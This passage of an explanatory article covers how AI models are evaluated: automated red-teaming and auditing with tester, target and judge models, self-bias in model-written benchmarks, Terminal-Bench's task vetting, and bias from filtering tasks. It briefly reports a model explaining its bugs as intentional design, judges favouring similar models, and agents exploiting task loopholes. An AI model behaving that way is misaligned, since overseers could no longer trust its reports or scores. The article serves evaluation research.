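3. A fresh instance, the target, responds to that situation without seeing the tester's instructions.
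4. A judge, which may be a program, a model or a person, decides whether the response was bad.
5. The tester sees the result and writes new situations.

Perez and colleagues helped establish this approach in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022). They had DeepMind's Gopher model write questions for a chatbot built on Gopher, and a separate classifier flagged tens of thousands of the replies as offensive. When they trained the question-writer to provoke such replies, it succeeded more often, but its questions became less varied, as can also happen in self-play.

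Those tests mostly used single questions, but behavioural auditing now often covers whole conversations in which the target uses tools. In Petri, an open-source system that Anthropic released in 2025, an auditor model plays the user and simulates the tools' responses over many turns, and a judge model scores the transcript.

A tester can find a weakness it shares with the target, because it only has to produce a situation that triggers the weakness, and the judge then identifies the failure. As in hardening, feedback from each attempt can make up for the tester's poor self-knowledge. The tester is more likely to miss a failure that appears only in situations that neither instance would generate.

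Using a copy of the target is riskier when the copy is the judge. If the target treats some behaviour as acceptable, a judge with the same weights may accept it too, and judges tend to give higher scores to models similar to themselves. Claude Opus 4.8's habit of explaining bugs as intentional design would be especially harmful in a judge. When the bad behaviour leaves a clear trace, such as a deleted file or an altered test, a program can check for it instead and avoid these problems. Judging whether an explanation misled someone usually requires a person or at least a different model.

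It is harder to say whether testers from the same family or a different one find a wider range of failures. The other company's model did better in Otterson's pilot, but the testers were looking for gaps in test suites rather than bad behaviour. A fair comparison would give both testers the same budget, use a judge from neither family, and count the distinct kinds of failure each one found. Comparing success rates would be misleading, because a tester could achieve a high rate by finding the same failure repeatedly.

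### Choosing a checker

A second instance is often a good first check because it is cheap and catches slips. Having GPT-5.5 review its own code cost an extra 12 cents per problem and raised its pass rate by 13 points. If the second instance can run code, it also gets evidence that doesn't depend on its reading of the code, such as a crash or a mutant that the tests fail to catch.

Checking an answer can also be much easier than producing one, as with the factoring challenge. This is only partly true of reviewing code against written instructions. To see that the voucher total should be £50, the reviewer has to interpret the rules, and the writer went wrong at that step.

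A different model is worth adding when it is at least as capable as the first and makes different mistakes. Claude's reviews of GPT-5.5's code cost about 25 cents per problem, twice as much as GPT-5.5's reviews of its own code, and got six more programs past the tests. But a second model also adds mistakes of its own. In Song's experiment, about 7% of the false alarms from other companies' models were incorrect claims that features or tools familiar to Claude did not exist, possibly because the models learned different things in training.

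**A person** helps most in deciding what the program should do. Having people check everything takes a lot of time. Chen and colleagues spent more than 24 hours reviewing each game before they accepted it as a correct reference, and both a game designer and an AI researcher had to approve it. But a person can often supply a small piece of evidence that no model has. The shop's owner could work out the total for one £55 order in a few seconds, and that figure would expose the mistake in both the program and its tests.

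**A formal check** proves that a program obeys a precisely stated rule for every possible input, so it catches rare cases that tests would miss. Writing that rule takes skill and time. If the same model translates the shop's instructions into the rule, it may again apply the £50 limit to the price before the voucher, and the faulty program will pass the check. A person can guard against this by reading the rule, which is usually much shorter than the program.

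## Building benchmarks from challenges written by models

A developer choosing between several models might have one of them write a set of challenges, then give the set to all of them. The scores may favor the model that wrote the challenges, even though every model faces the same tasks. The tasks may happen to suit that model, its validity gate may have removed drafts in its blind spots, and its other instances may repeat mistakes in its reference solutions. Other models from the same family might share these advantages.

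An easy test may fail to separate good models from better ones, but it is unfair only if the author has a home advantage.

### How much models gain on their own benchmarks

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Silencer*, had seven models write benchmarks in mathematics and language understanding, then tested each model on all of them. To adjust for differences in difficulty, they divided each model's accuracy on a benchmark by the average accuracy of a group of reference models. They defined a model's self-bias as this ratio on its own benchmark minus the same ratio on a benchmark written by people.

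The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. On a mathematics benchmark where the reference models average 60%, a self-bias of 0.103 adds about six points to the score of the model that wrote the benchmark.

Yuan, Li and colleagues also measured three possible causes of the advantage separately. In mathematics, wrong reference answers had the largest effect (0.092), followed by the choice of topics (0.025) and the style of writing (0.021). Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from instances repeating the same mistakes, rather than from skill at solving familiar problems. The estimate for topics is less certain because OpenAI's o3-mini reworded and answered the questions, which people should have done.

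One remedy is to use several generators. The models pool topic ideas, reword one another's questions and see one another's answers before settling on a reference answer. In mathematics, these steps lowered self-bias only from 0.121 to 0.100. Mixing the generators' questions into a single benchmark lowered it to 0.022, and giving more weight to generators whose results agreed with the pooled results lowered it to 0.014. The correlation between the models' scores and their scores on the human-written benchmark also rose from 0.79 to 0.94.

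Mixing questions from several models works largely by dilution, since with five generators each model wrote only a fifth of the questions it faces. Mixing can't remove mistakes that all the generators share, and the weighting could even favour generators that make the most common mistakes.

#### Advantages without an answer key

A model can also gain an advantage from writing the questions when there are no reference answers that could be wrong. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write texts in four languages with relatively little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara. All three models translated the texts into English. The model that wrote each set then judged the translations, and every model ranked itself first.

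Models benefited from both writing the texts and judging the translations. When a separate scoring program was the judge, models still ranked between 0.09 and 0.24 places higher on their own texts than on other models' texts. When the model that wrote the texts was also the judge, its gain was between 0.26 and 0.55 places.

The models wrote repetitive texts in these languages, and about 22% of Gemini's got stuck repeating phrases. Models translated their own repetitive texts better than other models did. The bias shrank when the benchmark kept only the quarter of each model's texts that were least similar to its other texts. In a separate test with English and Korean chat prompts, Gemini and Claude showed almost no self-bias, although GPT-4.1 still ranked itself about 0.2 places too high. Self-bias may therefore be small for code in popular programming languages, which models have seen in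 huge quantities.

#### Evidence from code

*DevBench* (Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues, 2026) found no clear sign that models do better on tasks written by a model from their own family. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 wrote 1,800 code-completion tasks, and nine newer models attempted them. Once the analysis allowed for differences between solvers, generators, programming languages and types of task, sharing a family with the generator made only a small difference that was not statistically significant. The models also ranked in nearly the same order on each generator's tasks, with correlations of at least 0.91.

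No model attempted its own tasks, so this result is weak evidence about self-bias. People also reviewed every task and may have removed some faults that would favour the model that wrote it.

*AutoCodeBench* (2025) used only DeepSeek models to write and check its problems, so that any bias would favour one known family. The paper says there may be a minimal bias towards DeepSeek. However, the step in which DeepSeek-R1 criticised the problems helped OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro more than it helped DeepSeek-V3. A generator's habits may therefore benefit models from other families more than models from its own.

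### How Terminal-Bench obtains its tasks

Terminal-Bench 3.0, the benchmark that prompted the microblog experiment, gets its ideas mainly from people. The first release, in July 2026, had 74 tasks in seven domains, and Terminal-Bench credits more than 100 contributors and reviewers. Scale AI, which recruits experts to produce data, contributed more Terminal-Bench 3.0 tasks than any other organisation.

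Terminal-Bench has restricted model-written material because of the same problem the microblog author found. Its *Contributing* guide, written for an earlier version, warns that heavy use of coding assistants may produce tasks that are "artificially easy for those models". The guide asks people to write the task descriptions and solutions themselves, but lets assistants generate other files if a person checks them. Under that policy, the microblog author could have used an agent's cipher code but not its description of the challenge.

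Bercovich is slightly less strict in his advice to contributors and accepts model-written instructions if a person edits them heavily. He mainly objects that they read like prompts, with repetition and hints that help the solver succeed. Such instructions could make a task easier for every model, including those that don't share weights with the model that wrote them.

#### Checking difficulty and solvability

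Terminal-Bench's call for version 3.0 tasks aimed for 100, of which the best models would solve at most 30% at release. Contributors had to get approval for an idea before building it. The rubric that Bercovich quotes rejects any task that an average undergraduate could solve in under a few days.

Reviewers also run frontier agents on each task and read what the agents did, to tell difficult tasks from unfair or broken ones. Bercovich recalls that GPT-5 once opened the text editor nano and got stuck because it didn't know how to use it. That is a real weakness in the agent, but it may be unrelated to what the task was meant to test.

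Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026), by a reviewer at a data company that supports the benchmark, describes further checks. The reference solution must get full marks, and doing nothing must get zero. Another check has agents try to cheat, because a difficult task may have an easy loophole. Bercovich reports that an audit of five public terminal benchmarks found such loopholes in more than 15% of tasks.

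The Snorkel AI reviewer checked whether the hardest tasks in the final set were solvable and still found a small number that were not. In some, the instructions did not match the tests, and in others the time limit was too short for the work. Each of these tasks had a reference solution that passed the tests.

#### Scores and the current version

At release, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.4% of the tasks and Claude Fable 5 solved 33.8%, slightly above the intended limit. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.8, solved 21.1%.

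Terminal-Bench 4.0 replaced version 3.0 in August 2026. It is a revision of the same task set, with eight tasks removed, 19 of the remaining 66 fixed, and a limit of eight hours for each task. Two of the removed tasks were saturated, meaning that every model in the latest generation had solved them in all five attempts.

In late October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led Snorkel AI's copy of the leaderboard with 64.8%. Newer models account for much of the rise, but the revision also changed the scores of older ones. Claude Fable 5 rose from 33.8% on version 3.0 to 44.5% on version 4.0, while Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 14.6% to 12.4%. Different run settings may explain part of these changes. Terminal-Bench advises developers to report the version number with each score.

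### Keeping only the tasks that a model fails

A quick way to make a generated benchmark harder is to run a strong model on it and discard every task the model solves. This necessarily lowers that model's score and can make it look worse than an equally capable model.

Suppose a benchmark builder has 1,000 valid tasks. Model A always fails 300 of them and solves each of the other 700 six times out of seven. Model B is equally capable overall but has different weaknesses. The builder runs A once and keeps the 400 tasks that A fails, of which B can solve 200.

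| | All 1,000 tasks | The 400 tasks A failed |
|---|---|---|
| A, in the run used as the filter | 60% | 0% |
| A, in a new run | 60% | 21% |
| B | 60% | 50% |

A does a little better in the new run because 100 of its failures were slips. It still seems much weaker than B, but if the builder had filtered the challenges with B instead, B would have seemed weaker.

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found, in experiments with 18 language models, that filtering lowered scores most when the tested model and the filter came from the same pretrained model. The ranking of models also depended on the choice of filter, especially when the filter was strong.

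Keeping only the problems a model can solve can inflate that model's score. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) kept only physics problems that GPT-5 had solved, allowing it three attempts at the hard ones. The paper warns that problems written by Gemini 3 Pro or filtered by GPT-5 probably favour those models' families. The problems were meant for training, where the paper says this bias should matter little, and not for comparing models.

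#### Broken tasks survive the filter

A filter that keeps only the tasks a model fails will keep hard tasks, but also broken tasks that nobody can pass. Suppose 50 of 1,000 drafts are broken and the filter model solves 90% of the 950 sound ones. It fails 95 sound tasks and all 50 broken ones, so 34% of the remaining tasks are broken, up from 5% of the drafts. A better model that solves 98% of the sound tasks would fail only 19 of them, along with the same 50 broken ones, so 72% of the benchmark would be broken.

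Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, gives the general formula:

θ = π*c* / *f*

Here π is the share of drafts that are broken, *c* is the share of broken drafts that pass the filter, and *f* is the share of all drafts that pass. In the first example, θ = 0.05 × 1 / 0.145, or about 0.34.

Guo measured the effect on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs whose labels people have since rechecked. About 11% of the images had a wrong label, but the share rose to 28% among images that one standard classifier got wrong and 61% among those that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong. The exact rates won't carry over to code, but keeping only the tasks that models fail will raise the share of broken tasks whenever models solve sound tasks more often than broken ones.

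Having people check the items that remain after filtering can help. For ImageNet-A, a hard image benchmark, people picked out clear pictures of single objects from the filtered images. Guo estimates that 10% of its labels are wrong, about the same as in ImageNet as a whole. In another benchmark, ImageNet-Hard, 32% of the images taken from ImageNet had no correct label among the accepted answers. But scoring models against corrected labels changed the best model's accuracy by only about one point and moved the top ten models by at most two places. Broken items can therefore make up much of a benchmark without changing its ranking much, at least when they lower all the models' scores about equally.

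Coding benchmarks have had similar problems. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* page reports that the revision fixed 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Some had time or memory limits that were too tight, and some had instructions that didn't match the tests. After the fixes, every task was solved, though newer models may be part of the reason.

Terminal-Bench also looks for tasks that frontier agents fail, but its reviewers read the failures before accepting a task, which helps them catch broken tasks. The selection is still biased against the agents used for it, which may rank below equally good agents that played no part. A builder can avoid that problem by leaving the models used for filtering off the leaderboard, as P2NPCBench did with its panel of solvers, though close relatives of those models may still be at a disadvantage.

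### An experiment that would isolate the same-model effect

Neither the mathematics contest, which left out models' attempts at their own problems, nor the puzzle duels, which relied on each author's own solutions, could measure home advantage cleanly. A more complete experiment would have four steps:

1. Several models write the same number of challenges, with the same instructions, tools and budget.
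2. People, or models that aren't taking part, check every challenge and establish the correct answer independently. They keep all the valid ones, including any that no solver can manage.
3. Fresh instances of every model attempt every challenge, including those their own model wrote, without seeing the generator's notes.
4. Every solver gets the same time, tools and number of attempts, such as five per challenge.

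The analysis would add one term to the Rasch formula from the mathematics contest:

logit P(solve) = solver ability − task difficulty + γ · same model

The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(P / (1 − P)). "Same model" equals 1 when the solver wrote the challenge and 0 otherwise. γ therefore measures how much better a model does on its own challenges than its ability and their difficulty would predict.

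If γ is zero, authorship makes no difference. If it is 0.7, authorship doubles the odds of success, raising a 50% chance to about 67%. A negative γ would mean models do worse than expected on their own challenges, perhaps because they have learned to target their own weaknesses.

#### Reading the results

The solve rates below are invented. In this example, γ is 0.7 for all three models and, to keep the arithmetic simple, all of an author's challenges are equally hard.

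| Author | A as solver | B as solver | C as solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **77%** | 38% | 18% |
| B | 88% | **85%** | 50% |
| C | 95% | 88% | **85%** |

A and C have the same advantage on their own challenges, but their solve rates don't show this because A is a strong solver that writes hard challenges, while C is a weak solver that writes easy ones. A solves 77% of its own challenges and 88% and 95% of the others', so it seems to be worse at its own. C solves 85% of its own but only 18% and 50% of the others', so its advantage seems enormous.

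To find A's advantage on its own challenges, we can use C to compare the difficulty of A's and B's challenges, because C wrote neither set. C solves 50% of B's (a logit of 0) and 18% of A's (about −1.5), so A's are about 1.5 logits harder. A solves 88% of B's challenges, a logit of about 2. If A had no advantage, its logit on its own challenges should be about 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, or 62%. Its actual rate is 77%, a logit of about 1.2, and the difference of about 0.7 is γ.

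We have to estimate difficulty from other solvers' results because a model's success on its own challenges depends on both their difficulty and any advantage it has as their author. If only A had attempted its challenges, we couldn't tell from its 77% whether they were moderately hard and A had an advantage, or they were easier and it had none. Estimating difficulty from A's own results would hide any advantage by making the challenges look easier than they are.

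Two models are enough to estimate a single γ shared by both. Estimating a separate γ for each model requires at least three models, so that for every pair of authors there is a solver that wrote neither set of challenges.

#### Size and interpretation

Small experiments would miss an effect of this size. With 100 challenges per author and one attempt at each, the calculation for A would have a margin of error of roughly ±1, so γ could be anywhere between about −0.3 and 1.7. Fitting all the results together or adding models would narrow this range, and using four times as many challenges would halve it. Repeating attempts at the same challenges reduces the effect of luck but can't show whether the result would hold for new challenges.

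If six models each wrote 100 challenges and attempted all 600 five times, the experiment would require 18,000 attempts. Snorkel AI lists a cost of about $4,700 for Claude Opus 5.5's leaderboard run on the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, so a full experiment with tasks that long would be very expensive. Short programming problems would be a more realistic place to start.

A positive γ could have more than one cause. Independent answers would remove the effect of repeated mistakes in the reference solutions, but a model might still benefit from familiar topics or wording. Researchers could have an outside model reword every challenge and then run the solvers again. If γ fell, wording was probably part of the advantage. They could also add a term for solvers from the same model family as the challenge's author, to test whether those models benefit too.
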